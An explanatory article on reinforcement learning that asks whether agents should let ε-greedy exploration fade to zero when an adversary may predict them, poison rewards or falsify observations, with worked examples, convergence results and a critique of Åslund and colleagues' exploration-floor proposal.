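# Greedy or unpredictable: whether reinforcement-learning agents should stop exploring when an adversary may be present

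## Exploration, predictability and three kinds of adversary

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Early in training, the agent has to try many actions to find out what they are worth. As it learns, the usual training schedule gradually reduces the share of random actions until the agent nearly always takes the action it rates best. This makes the agent efficient but also predictable, and some environments contain an adversary who profits from predicting it. Researchers disagree about whether the agent should keep some randomness for that reason, and about how much and what kind.

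### A guessing game

In a simple example of the problem, an agent opens one of two boxes each round, and one of them holds a prize. Before each round, an adversary puts the prize in the box that the agent is less likely to open. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a version of this game in a set of small test environments for safety problems.

Suppose the foe has a copy of the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the policy is deterministic, the agent always opens the same box, the foe fills the other one, and the agent wins 0% of rounds. An agent that flips a fair coin wins 50%, wherever the prize is. An ε-greedy agent opens its favourite box except that, with probability ε, it picks one of the two at random. Half of those random picks land on the other box, where the foe puts the prize, so the agent wins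 ε/2 of rounds, or 5% when ε = 0.1.

An agent that opens the left box with probability p wins a share min(p, 1 − p) of the rounds, which is largest at p = 1/2. So 50% is the game's minimax value, the best average result an agent can guarantee against the worst opponent. An ε-greedy agent reaches it only at ε = 1, when it always chooses a box uniformly at random.

The coin is a poor choice against other opponents. Leike and colleagues also let a friend place the prize, who tries to put it where the agent will look, and ran a lottery in which chance decides the placement. The table gives the win rates for all three cases, assuming that the lottery fills the left box 60% of the time and that the agent has learned to favour the left.

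| Policy | Foe | Lottery (60% left) | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the favourite box | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 59% | 95% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Game theorists call the contest with the foe matching pennies. In the version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), two agents each show one side of a penny, and one earns a point when the sides match and the other when they differ. Randomness helps only against an opponent who responds to the agent. If the opponent shows the same side every time, the matching player's best policy is to show that side every time too.

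### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

A simple example is a delivery robot with two states. At the depot, it can choose the road or the towpath along a canal. The road is slow, delivers the parcel for a reward of 6, and ends the trip. Taking the towpath gives a reward of −1 and brings the robot to the second state, beside the water. There it can go straight on, which delivers the parcel for a reward of 10, or swerve, which puts it in the canal for a reward of −90.

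The agent keeps a Q-value for each action in each state, which is its estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there. Once the robot has learned the task and goes straight on beside the canal, the road has a Q-value of 6 and the towpath has a Q-value of −1 + 10 = 9. The towpath is then the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value.

But the robot does not start with these numbers. Suppose all its estimates begin at zero and it happens to take the road first. The road's estimate rises towards 6, the towpath's stays at zero, and a robot that always takes the greedy action will use the road for ever without discovering the better route. This is why a learner must explore, which Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, defines as deliberately taking a non-greedy action purely to gather information. The simplest and most widely used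 method is the ε-greedy rule. With K actions available, it sets

- probability of the greedy action = 1 − ε + ε/K
- probability of each other action = ε/K

The first line includes an extra ε/K because the random pick covers all K actions, including the greedy one. Sasikumar classes the rule as undirected exploration because the agent ignores what it has learned about the environment when it picks the random action. With ε = 0.1, the robot beside the canal swerves into the water on one visit in twenty, however often it has done so before.

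### Two ways of learning from a random move

Two standard algorithms treat these random moves differently. In both, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then shifts its old estimate towards a new one by a fraction α, the learning rate. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

| Algorithm | Update |
|---|---|
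| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)], with the maximum over all actions b |
| Sarsa | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where a′ is the action the agent really takes next |

The update rules of Q-learning and Sarsa differ in only one term. Q-learning is called off-policy because it uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, and so learns the value of greedy behaviour. Sarsa is on-policy because it uses the value of the next action the agent chooses, even when that choice is random.

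For the delivery robot (with γ = 1), this difference determines which route it learns to prefer. Q-learning values the towpath at 9, because the best action beside the canal is to go straight on. Sarsa's update target is 9 on most trips, but −91 when a random move tips the robot into the water. With ε = 0.1, the average target is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−91) = 4, which is less than the road's 6. The Sarsa robot therefore learns to prefer the road and earns an average of 5.9 per trip, including its occasional random choices at the depot. The Q-learning robot prefers the towpath, still falls in on some trips, and earns an average of 4.1.

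Sarsa's value for the towpath is 9 − 50ε. This exceeds the road's value once ε drops below 0.06, and the two algorithms agree as ε goes to zero. If ε stays high, they can settle on different behaviour indefinitely, so anyone who proposes permanent randomness has to specify the learning algorithm.

### Three kinds of adversary

An MDP has fixed rules, so the canal stays where it is whatever the robot's habits. The foe in the box game breaks that assumption, because the reward for opening the left box depends on how likely the agent was to open it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses such policy-dependent environments and cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues. They showed that agents that learn action values can settle only on a policy whose actions are still the best ones after the environment has responded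 to it, and that these agents may also miss the best policy. In the box game, the agent fails to settle because the foe leaves the favourite box empty, that box's Q-value falls below the other's, the favourite changes, and the foe moves the prize again.

A *predicting adversary* forecasts the agent's next action and arranges the environment against it. An everyday example is a burglar who has watched a night guard make the same round at the same hour. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) interprets the two-box game similarly, with an attacker who plans to strike one of two targets and a defender who earns a reward only by going to the right one.

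*Reward poisoning* alters the rewards that the agent receives while it learns. For example, a restaurant owner might post false one-star reviews of a rival to mislead an app that learns from ratings where to send diners. In the delivery example, an attacker could change the recorded reward for every towpath delivery from 10 to 2. The towpath's Q-value would fall from 9 to 1, and the robot would learn to take the road although neither route had changed. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews earlier work in which altered rewards led Q-learning to the policy that the attacker had chosen. When the task is small enough to store its Q-values in a table, the number of steps an adaptive attack needs grows only polynomially with the number of states.

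An *observation attack* changes what the agent perceives without changing the true state. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) give the example of a self-driving car that receives traffic reports by radio. An attacker broadcasts false reports of jams on the main roads, and the car diverts to a small forest road where an ambush is waiting. This attack also requires prediction, since the ambushers must know which way the car will turn after it receives the false report. Åslund and colleagues base their case for randomness on this need for prediction, because a car that sometimes takes another route is harder to ambush.

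### What the adversary can see

How well randomness protects an agent depends largely on whether the adversary acts before or after the agent's random draw, which here means the outcome of the coin flip, not its odds. The 50% in the box game holds only because the adversary has to place the prize before seeing how the coin lands. If it saw the coin first, it would win every round. An observation attacker also acts before the draw. It feeds the agent a false input but cannot be sure which action a random policy will then pick. In reward poisoning, the reward comes after the action, so an attacker who watches the agent can see which action was drawn and set the false reward to match.

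The policy is hard to keep secret. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the policy's structure, parameters and training algorithm, from black-box attackers, who know none of these. A black-box attacker trains a substitute policy that behaves roughly like the target and uses it to plan the attack. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) needs even less. It uses recordings of the task done safely, which need not come from the victim, and the observations it intercepts during the attack. The foe that Leike and colleagues built doesn't read the policy either. It estimates the agent's next choice from past choices, giving recent ones more weight. This kind of estimate can reveal the probabilities an agent uses, but if the agent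 chooses by flipping a fair coin, the foe still can't predict the next flip.

Knowing the learning rule matters most to an attacker who poisons rewards, because the attack works through the update. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier attacks that some attackers monitor the agent's Q-values and adjust the false rewards accordingly. Others start without knowing how the environment works and, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), must learn how to attack from interaction. A predicting adversary doesn't need to know the learning rule to forecast a single move, but with that knowledge it could do more, such as letting the agent win a few rounds to build a habit it can exploit later. The rule no longer matters for an observation attack on an agent that has finished training, because the policy has stopped changing.

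### Should ε go to zero?

In practice, engineers usually lower ε to near zero. Leike and colleagues, for example, reduced one agent's exploration rate from 1 to 0.01 over 900,000 steps in most of their environments. Åslund and colleagues ask whether this is still right when an adversary may be present. They describe a trade-off between the probability that the agent ends up following the optimal policy and the probability that it escapes a dangerous situation created by the adversary. In their view, earlier work on agents that humans can safely interrupt implicitly set the second probability to zero.

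Researchers have given three answers:

- Let ε fade to zero, because in a fixed environment a schedule that keeps trying every action while tending to the greedy one (GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration") provably leads to the optimal policy.
- Keep an exploration floor, a positive level below which the chance of random action never falls; Åslund and colleagues do this by splitting ε into a learning part that fades and a robustness part that stays.
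- Choose the probabilities to suit the opponent, as a game theorist would with a mixed strategy, which in the box game means a fair coin against the foe and the same box every time with the friend.

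## The case for letting exploration fade to zero

Researchers who let ε fade to zero reason that a random move gives up some reward now in return for information. Once the agent's estimates are accurate, another random move provides no useful information, so the agent should stop exploring. This reasoning has strong mathematical support for an environment that never changes.

### The best policy needs no randomness

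In an MDP with a finite number of actions and a discount factor below 1, some deterministic policy does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, including those that randomise or use the agent's whole history. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof.

The proof starts from the Markov property. The most that an agent can still expect to earn from a state depends only on that state, and not on how the agent got there. Call this amount V\*(s). If the agent takes action a in state s and then does as well as possible, it earns on average

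Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V\*(s′) over the possible next states s′).

The agent is now choosing among K actions, each with a fixed value. If it randomises, it earns a weighted average of those values, which can't exceed the largest one. So the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action, and the same argument applies in every state it reaches afterwards.

At the depot, the delivery robot can take the road, worth 6, or the towpath, worth 9. If it tosses a coin, it earns 7.5 on average, and if it takes the towpath 90% of the time, it earns 8.7. Any chance of taking the road brings the average below 9. Randomising avoids such a loss only when there is a tie for best, and even then it doesn't raise the average.

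The textbook also proves that an agent who knows Q\* acts optimally by taking the greedy action in every state. But the agent first has to learn Q\*, which requires exploration.

### Fading without stopping too soon

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, worked out what a fading schedule must satisfy. They call a learning policy GLIE if it meets two conditions:

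- In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
- In the limit, it takes the greedy action with probability 1.

One schedule that meets both is ε = c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Each state has its own ε, so the agent keeps exploring in states it has rarely visited even after it has nearly stopped exploring in others.

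This ε tends to zero, but the agent still tries everything infinitely often. On its i-th visit to a state, the agent takes any given action with probability at least c/(iK). Over all visits, these probabilities add up to at least (c/K)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. Singh and colleagues then apply an extended form of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, which guarantees that an event happens infinitely often with probability 1 if its chances sum to infinity. They need the extended form because the agent's choices aren't independent, since what it learns on one visit affects what it does on the next.

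This argument fails for a faster schedule such as ε = 1/n(s)², because the exploration probabilities have a finite sum. With two actions, the agent would randomly pick the non-greedy one only 0.82 times on average in its lifetime, so it could easily settle on the wrong action and never correct the mistake.

An agent can try an action infinitely often and still try it very rarely. With two actions and c = 0.9, an agent following the schedule c/n(s) randomly tries the non-greedy action six or seven times in the first million visits to a state, and about three more times by the billionth.

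Boltzmann exploration can also be made GLIE. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), so it tries a near-best action more often than a terrible one. As β grows, the agent becomes greedier. Singh and colleagues set β to ln n(s) divided by the largest gap between the best action's Q-value and any other action's. Every action then keeps a probability of at least 1/(K·n(s)), which again sums to infinity over repeated visits.

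### What Sarsa and Q-learning converge to

Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa's Q-values converge to Q\*, and its policy to an optimal one, with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The agent follows a GLIE policy in a finite MDP.
- It stores a separate Q-value for each state and action in a table.
- For each state and action, the learning rates α lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.
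- The rewards have finite variance.

The infinite sum of learning rates lets an estimate move as far as needed from a bad starting value. The finite sum of their squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. Setting α = 1/k on the k-th update of an estimate satisfies both requirements.

The proof compares Sarsa with Q-learning. Their update targets differ by γ[Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, b)], which is zero whenever the agent's next action is greedy. As random moves become rarer, the average difference shrinks to zero. In the delivery example, this average difference is the 50ε that Sarsa subtracts from the towpath's value.

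Singh and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so their guarantee doesn't cover a task in which a single mistake is irreversible. An engineer also can't use the guarantee to work out how many steps the agent will need.

Q-learning requires less, since its values converge to Q\* as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, even if it always acts uniformly at random. With ε fixed at 0.1, the Q-learning robot therefore learns the correct value of every action but still occasionally swerves into the canal. Under a GLIE schedule, its behaviour also becomes optimal.

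With a constant ε, Sarsa converges to the best policy available to an agent that must keep making random moves. Singh and colleagues state this for any rule, such as ε-greedy, that ranks the actions in each state and chooses the action at each rank with a fixed probability. Sarsa finds the ranking that earns the most under those probabilities, while ranking the actions by Q\* may earn less. This is why, at ε = 0.1, the Sarsa robot earns 5.9 per trip and the Q-learning robot earns 4.1.

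In their own three-state example, the change of ranking matters much less than the exploration. Without exploratory moves, one action in a particular state is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. When half of all moves are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8. Switching to the second action gains an exploring agent 0.2, but exploring lowers the value of the best action by 17.

Singh and colleagues call permanent exploration with Sarsa "somewhat self-contradictory". Their proof still requires the learning rate to go to zero, so the agent keeps exploring but eventually can't learn from what it finds. To benefit from a late discovery, it would also have to keep its learning rate from going to zero, and then noise would keep changing its estimates.

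They acknowledge that fading has a drawback too, because the agent adapts more and more slowly. Suppose the council repaves the road after the delivery robot's 10,000th trip, and the road is now worth 12 instead of 6. Over the next 10,000 trips, a robot on the schedule 0.9/n(s) will randomly try the road about 0.3 times on average, so it will probably miss the improvement. A robot with a constant ε of 0.1 will try it about 500 times.

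### The price of a constant ε

The simplest setting for measuring how much reward an agent loses by exploring forever is a bandit problem, an MDP with only one state. Each action is called an arm, after the lever of a slot machine, and has its own fixed average reward. The agent pulls one arm per round. An arm's gap is how far its average reward falls below the best arm's. Regret is the total reward the agent loses by not always pulling the best arm.

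Suppose the agent has already identified the best arm but keeps ε constant. It pulls each of the other arms with probability ε/K, so it loses

(ε/K) × (the sum of the gaps)

in every round. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds. The loss never slows down, however well the agent knows the arms.

In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved that regret stays within a constant multiple of ln n if ε decays in proportion to 1/n, where n is the round number. Their schedule is ε = min(1, bK/(d²n)), where K is the number of arms, d is a positive number no larger than the smallest gap in mean reward between the best arm and a worse one, and b is a large enough constant (above 5, for instance). With two arms, d = 0.1 and b = 6, the agent acts entirely at random for 1,200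 rounds and then lets ε fall as 1,200/n. The table compares only the losses from random pulls.

| Rounds | Constant ε = 0.1 | Fading ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 187 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 464 |
| 100,000,000 | 500,000 | 740 |

The fading schedule has higher regret at first, but lower regret after about 60,000 rounds. The table slightly understates the constant ε's regret in the early rounds, because an agent that explores less at the start is more likely to spend time on the wrong arm. Auer and colleagues cite a 1985 proof by Lai and Robbins that, under mild assumptions about the rewards, any method's regret must in the long run grow at least as fast as a multiple of ln n.

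The schedule is hard to choose because the guarantee requires knowing a lower bound on the gap before the agent has learned anything about the arms. Auer and colleagues also tested their methods on seven sets of arms, running each set 100 times for 100,000 pulls. With the best b for each set, fading ε-greedy almost always performed best. But no single b worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance usually dropped quickly when b was wrong. When b was too low, regret grew linearly, as it does with a constant ε.

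They also analysed UCB1, a method that makes no random moves and can be used without knowing the gap. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln n / m) to each arm's average reward, where m is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm, and then pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus grows until the agent pulls it again. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, their bound on UCB1's regret over a million rounds is about 1,106.

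ε-greedy explores by choosing arms at random, but UCB1 explores forever without randomness. Anyone who has seen its past pulls and rewards can calculate which arm it will choose next. So if random moves serve only to gather information, an agent may not need them even while it is still learning.

### The assumptions an adversary breaks

According to Sasikumar, classical reinforcement learning typically assumes that the environment is fully observable, Markov and ergodic (roughly, no mistake permanently cuts the agent off from part of it). The results above also require rewards and transition probabilities that are fixed and do not depend on the agent's policy. Each kind of adversary undermines different assumptions.

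Reward poisoning interferes with the fixed rewards. If the attacker alters them by a constant rule, for example by recording every towpath delivery as a 2, the agent still faces a valid MDP, and GLIE leads it to the optimal policy for the attacker's version of the task. If the attacker keeps changing the rule, the estimates may have no fixed Q\* to converge to. The bandit guarantees have the same weakness. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) points out that earlier solutions almost always relied on statistical assumptions about the slot machines, and sets out to do without them.

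Under an observation attack, an agent that has learned the right action for every state can still take the wrong one, because it looks up the wrong row of its table. Åslund and colleagues argue that requiring the agent to become greedy is dangerous in this situation, so they want an exploration floor.

The theorem about deterministic policies no longer holds when an adversary predicts the agent's behavior. Its proof assumes that each action has a fixed value, so that randomizing can only average those values. In the box game with the foe, the values change with the agent's own probabilities, so the fair coin beats both of the deterministic policies it mixes.

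### Randomness without an adversary

An agent can need randomness even without an adversary. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed this with a problem that has two hidden states and two actions. Both states look the same to the agent, which is memoryless, so it chooses its action from the current observation alone.

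Their problem works like a shuttle train between two stations that its camera can't tell apart. The command "forward" takes the train from the first station to the second for a reward of 1, but at the second station it drives the train into the buffers, where it stays, for a reward of −1. "Reverse" takes the train from the second station to the first for a reward of 1, but at the first station it hits the buffers and stays there for a reward of −1. The table gives the total discounted reward for γ = 0.9.

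| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Best policy if the train could tell the stations apart | 10 |
| Always the same command | −8 at best |
| Each command with probability 1/2 | 0 |
| Alternating commands, which requires memory | 8 at worst |

A train that always goes forward makes at most one successful crossing, then hits the buffers on every later step. A train that chooses its direction by coin toss averages zero reward per step. Because the rewards can be any size, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan conclude that the best random policy can outperform the best deterministic one by any amount.

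A little randomness helps the train only slightly. An ε-greedy train whose greedy action is "forward" spends most of its time stuck at the second station, and its long-run average reward is −(1 − ε)² per step. At ε = 0.1 that is −0.81, compared with −1 for a train that never randomises. As in the box game, the train gets the full benefit of randomising only at ε = 1.

The theorem fails here for nearly the same reason as against the foe. The value of "forward" depends on how often the train is at each station, which depends on the train's own policy. Partial observation also affects Q-learning. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan prove that its final values then depend on how the agent explores, unlike in a fully observed MDP.

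Memory is the better solution for the train, which needs to remember only one command to alternate. In larger problems, an agent would have to estimate the hidden state from its past observations, which Williams and Singh describe as notoriously demanding in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. They instead tested agents that have no memory and learn how much to randomise.

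## The case for never becoming fully greedy

In May 2018, Åslund and colleagues posted a preprint arguing for an exploration floor. They argue that if someone tampers with an agent's perception, the agent may mistake a dangerous place for a familiar one and take an action that would be right in the familiar place. A fully greedy agent will keep taking that action, while a random move could get it out.

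Åslund and colleagues came to this problem from research on interruptibility, which asks how people can stop an agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which shares three authors with their preprint, describes Orseau and Armstrong's standard that the policy an agent learns despite interruptions must become optimal in the long run. They object that an agent meeting this standard eventually stops making random moves, so it has no way to escape if its perception fails.

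In their car example, the passenger gives up some time for extra safety, because the car takes the fastest route only with probability 1 − ε. They expect this to make an ambush difficult to plan, but a small ε makes little difference to a single choice. With two routes and ε = 0.05, the deceived car still takes the forest road 97.5% of the time. The passenger's odds improve if the car makes a new random draw at every junction. An ambush that requires the car to take the predicted turn at ten junctions in a row succeeds 78% of the time.

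### A trap with three states

The preprint makes the argument precise with a three-state, two-action MDP. Each cell gives the next state and the reward.

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| y | go to z, +0.1 | go to x, +0.1 |
| z | stay in z, −30 | go to y, +16 |
| x | go to y, +15 | stay in x, −1 |

The best policy is to go from y to z and back, which earns an average of 8.05 per step. Going from y to x and back earns 7.55. The wrong action loses the agent far more reward in z than in x. An operator can interrupt the agent only in y.

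Åslund and colleagues call an MDP *susceptible* while the agent still perceives every state correctly, and *infected* once at least one state can look like something else. An attacker, a faulty sensor or a software bug may cause the infection.

In the example, the infection makes z look exactly like y. The agent has learned to take action a in y, so it also takes a in z, loses 30 and stays in z. Because z still looks like y, a greedy agent repeats this forever and never reaches the real y, where the operator could stop it.

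An ε-greedy agent takes b by chance with probability ε/2 per step, so it needs 2/ε steps on average to leave z. At ε = 0.05 that is 40 steps, with a total reward of −1,154. The agent is then in y, and unless the operator interrupts it there, it will probably take a and return to z. Its long-run average reward is −28.1 per step, compared with −30 for the greedy agent.

So random moves achieve little here without an operator, but much more with an alert one. If the operator interrupts the agent on its first return to y, the expected loss stops at 1,154, while the greedy agent's loss grows without limit. But Åslund and colleagues point out that an attacker may also influence the operator, for example by adding music to the car's playlist that makes the passenger want to go faster.

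Åslund and colleagues' trade-off involves the probability of escape, but in this example any ε above zero makes escape certain eventually, so ε determines only how long it takes. The agent gets out within 100 steps 92% of the time at ε = 0.05 and 39% of the time at ε = 0.01. Escape would take longer in other traps. If the agent had twenty actions and only one led out, it would need 400 steps on average at ε = 0.05. If it had two actions but had to pick the unlikely one twice in a row, it would need 1,640.

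### The level of ε at which the agent avoids the trap

Åslund and colleagues also remark that above a certain ε, the best action in y changes from a to b, because a random mistake in z becomes too great a risk. They don't calculate this threshold, but it follows from the rewards.

Let m = ε/2 be the chance of a wrong move. The agent makes m/(1 − m) mistakes on average before it leaves z or x, so

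- a visit to z earns 16 − 30m/(1 − m)
- a visit to x earns 15 − m/(1 − m)

Both visits last equally long on average, so going to z is better only while 29m/(1 − m) < 1, which means m < 1/30, or ε < 1/15. The discount factor doesn't affect this threshold.

Sarsa accounts for the agent's own random moves, so at ε = 0.1 it learns to take b in y. This also protects the agent from the infection. When a random move puts the agent in z, it mistakes z for y and takes b, which happens to be the right action in z too. The table gives the average reward per step.

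| Policy | Before infection | After infection |
|---|---|---|
| a in y, ε = 0 | 8.05 | −30 |
| a in y, ε = 0.05 | 7.57 | −28.1 |
| b in y, ε = 0.1 | 7.32 | 7.32 |
| b in y, ε = 0 | 7.55 | 7.55 |

The last row weakens the case for permanent randomness. An engineer could train the agent at ε = 0.1, so it learns to avoid the state where mistakes lose a lot of reward, and then switch the random moves off. Before infection, this agent would earn 0.5 less per step than the optimal policy. The agent with ε = 0.05 loses nearly as much reward and still falls into the trap.

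This depends on the learning algorithm. Standard Q-learning ignores random moves when it estimates the value of actions, so it prefers a in y at every ε. At ε = 0.1, its reward is −26.2 per step after the infection. Åslund and colleagues use a modified Q-learning that replaces the maximum over the next Q-values with an average weighted by the exploration probabilities, and this version does switch to b.

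The switch also doesn't protect the agent against every infection. If x looked like y instead, a greedy agent that had learned to take b in y would take b in x and lose 1 per step forever. This loss is much smaller, because the agent has learned to go where a wrong action does little harm.

### A floor that keeps the convergence proof

Åslund and colleagues call the part of ε that stays constant ε∞. One of their schedules is

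ε = ε∞ + (1 − ε∞)c/√n

where n is the number of times the agent has made the current observation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With ε∞ = 0.05 and c = 1, ε starts at 1, falls to 0.145 at the 100th visit and reaches 0.06 at the 10,000th.

The height of the floor can matter a great deal. In the three-state example, this schedule drops below 1/15 at about the 3,250th visit, after which the best policy for an exploring agent leads through z again. With a floor of 0.07, exploration would never drop that low. After infection, the agent on this schedule averages −28 per step, while the agent with the 0.07 floor averages 7.4. But an engineer who doesn't know the rewards in advance can't tell that the threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.07.

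ε is an awkward measure for comparing exploration methods, because a random pick can land on the greedy action. Åslund and colleagues therefore define a generalised exploration parameter, ψ. For an ε-greedy agent with K actions,

ψ = ε − ε/K

which is the probability of taking a non-greedy action. An ε of 0.05 gives ψ = 0.025 with two actions and 0.04 with five. The same parameter also applies to rank-based exploration, the family of rules that Singh and colleagues analysed.

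They then extend GLIE to policies that never become greedy. A learning policy is "ψ∞-non-greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" if it meets four conditions:

- The agent visits every state, and takes every action there, infinitely often.
- In the limit, the learning problem has a single solution.
- ψ tends to a chosen value ψ∞.
- On the way, ψ stays between its starting value and ψ∞.

Setting ψ∞ = 0 gives GLIE again.

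Their main convergence theorem applies to the modified Q-learning, to Sarsa without interruptions, and to a variant of Sarsa that handles interruptions. The Q-values converge to the correct values for an agent that keeps making random moves at the rate ψ∞. The theorem requires roughly the same conditions as Singh and colleagues' result.

The proof separates two sources of error in each update. One is the distance between the current Q-values and the final ones, which the discount factor shrinks. The other arises because the schedule has not yet brought the agent to its final exploration rate. This error vanishes as ψ approaches ψ∞.

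For the first error to shrink, the rule that combines the next Q-values must be a non-expansion, meaning that if no Q-value changes by more than some amount, neither can the combined value. A weighted average by rank has this property. Boltzmann exploration generally lacks it, and Åslund and colleagues cite work by Asadi and Littman showing that it can then have two solutions. Boltzmann exploration satisfies the new definition only when it is entirely greedy or entirely random in the limit.

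Singh and colleagues' result assumes fixed rank probabilities. The new theorem allows them to change on the way to the floor and also covers some methods that don't use ranks.

### Leaving the adversary no plan B

Two agents can have the same ψ and still differ in how hard they are to ambush. Suppose two agents each have five actions and take a non-greedy one 8% of the time. On those occasions, the first always chooses the second-best action, while the second chooses evenly among all four alternatives, as ε-greedy exploration does at ε = 0.1. An attacker who can prepare for two actions will always be ready for the first agent, but will be ready for the second only 94% of the time.

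Åslund and colleagues measure this with the variance of the non-greedy probabilities. The variance is zero when the agent spreads them evenly, and 0.0012 for the agent that always falls back on its second choice. The preprint's formal definition mistakenly ranks the agent with the larger variance as more resilient. Åslund (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning (Master Thesis version)*, reversed the inequality and renamed the property *contingency resilience*, meaning resilience against an adversary's contingency plans.

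Spreading exploration evenly across actions helps only against an attacker who prepares for more than one action. An attacker who prepares only for the greedy action is ready 92% of the time against both agents. Even spreading also makes a disastrous action as likely as a harmless one, so Åslund's thesis, like the preprint, ends by rejecting plain ε-greedy exploration in favour of methods that make unsafe actions rare or impossible.

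### Gaps in the argument

The convergence theorem assumes that the MDP stays susceptible, so it applies only while the agent's perception is sound. It shows that an agent with an exploration floor can still learn, but no theorem in the preprint or the thesis bounds the agent's losses after infection. Neither includes an experiment. The only empirical evidence they cite that ε-greedy exploration helps against an adversary is from Leike and colleagues' box game, where the adversary predicts the agent's choices and leaves its perception intact. They also cite work by Mandlekar and colleagues, which made agents more robust by perturbing their observations or the environment during training rather than through ε-greedy exploration.

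The claim that a greedy agent stays in z forever also depends on the agent having stopped learning. If it is still learning, each loss of 30 lowers its estimate of the value of taking a in what looks like y. With standard Q-learning, γ = 0.9 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, three losses are enough to make b the greedy action, and b leads out of z.

A greedy agent takes longer to leave z if its learning rate has faded. Under the schedule α = 1/k, an agent that has already updated the estimate 10,000 times needs about 240 losses before its greedy choice changes. Random moves get such an agent out faster, since an agent with ε = 0.05 leaves z after 40 steps on average. But the learning rates in the convergence theorem have an infinite sum, so a greedy agent would also leave eventually.

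Memory would solve the problem in this example, as it does for the train that can't tell its stations apart. An agent that remembers taking a in y can infer that it is now in z, whatever it sees, so it can take b and keep earning 8.05 per step. Åslund and colleagues deliberately exclude agents that work out their hidden state in this way, arguing that in the worst case their conclusions would be unreliable. That is reasonable if the attacker can corrupt everything the agent has stored, but the attacker in this example changes only the appearance of one state.

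### Later theory on misread states

The preprint seems to have had little direct follow-up. Åslund and colleagues examined four exploration strategies and rejected three in their plain form: ε-greedy, Boltzmann and a related method called mellowmax. They kept rank-based exploration and a hybrid of it with mellowmax. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, incorrectly credit the preprint with four strategies that achieve its safety goals.

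Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) treat the same problem more generally in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their attacker can make each state look like any other state in a permitted set, and chooses whichever hurts the agent most. They prove that a random policy can do better against such an attacker than any deterministic one in at least one state.

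Their example has three states arranged in a circle, and in each the agent can stay or move on. Moving on gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and staying gives a reward of 1 in the other two. With γ = 0.99, the best policy has a value of 100 without an attack. The attacker can reduce this to 0 by making the first state look like the second and the other two look like the first, so that the agent always chooses the unrewarded action. An agent that chooses by coin flip has an expected return of 50 with or without the attack.

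Adding ε = 0.05 to the best policy gives only 2.5 under attack, because the agent takes the right action 2.5% of the time. But the same ε works well with a greedy policy of always staying, which false observations can't affect.

| Starting state | Always stay | Stay, with ε = 0.05 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 55 | 50 |
| Second | 100 | 76 | 50 |
| Third | 100 | 67 | 50 |

An agent that always stays earns nothing if it starts in the first state. If it occasionally moves at random, it escapes that state and does better than the coin from every starting state. This supports Åslund and colleagues' idea that a little randomness can free an agent from a trap. It works because the attacker can't manipulate the greedy action, so it can't lead the agent back to the first state.

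Zhang and colleagues also supply the kind of guarantee that the preprint lacks, a limit on the loss under attack:

loss ≤ C × (the largest distance between the agent's action probabilities in a state and in any state it could be mistaken for)

The distance is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for two different deterministic choices. C depends on the discount factor and the largest reward. For two ε-greedy policies with different greedy actions, the distance is 1 − ε, so a floor of 0.05 on ε lowers the limit by only 5%. If the greedy actions are the same, the distance is 0 and the attack has no effect, whatever ε is. This is why the agent that takes b in both y and z earns the same before and after infection.

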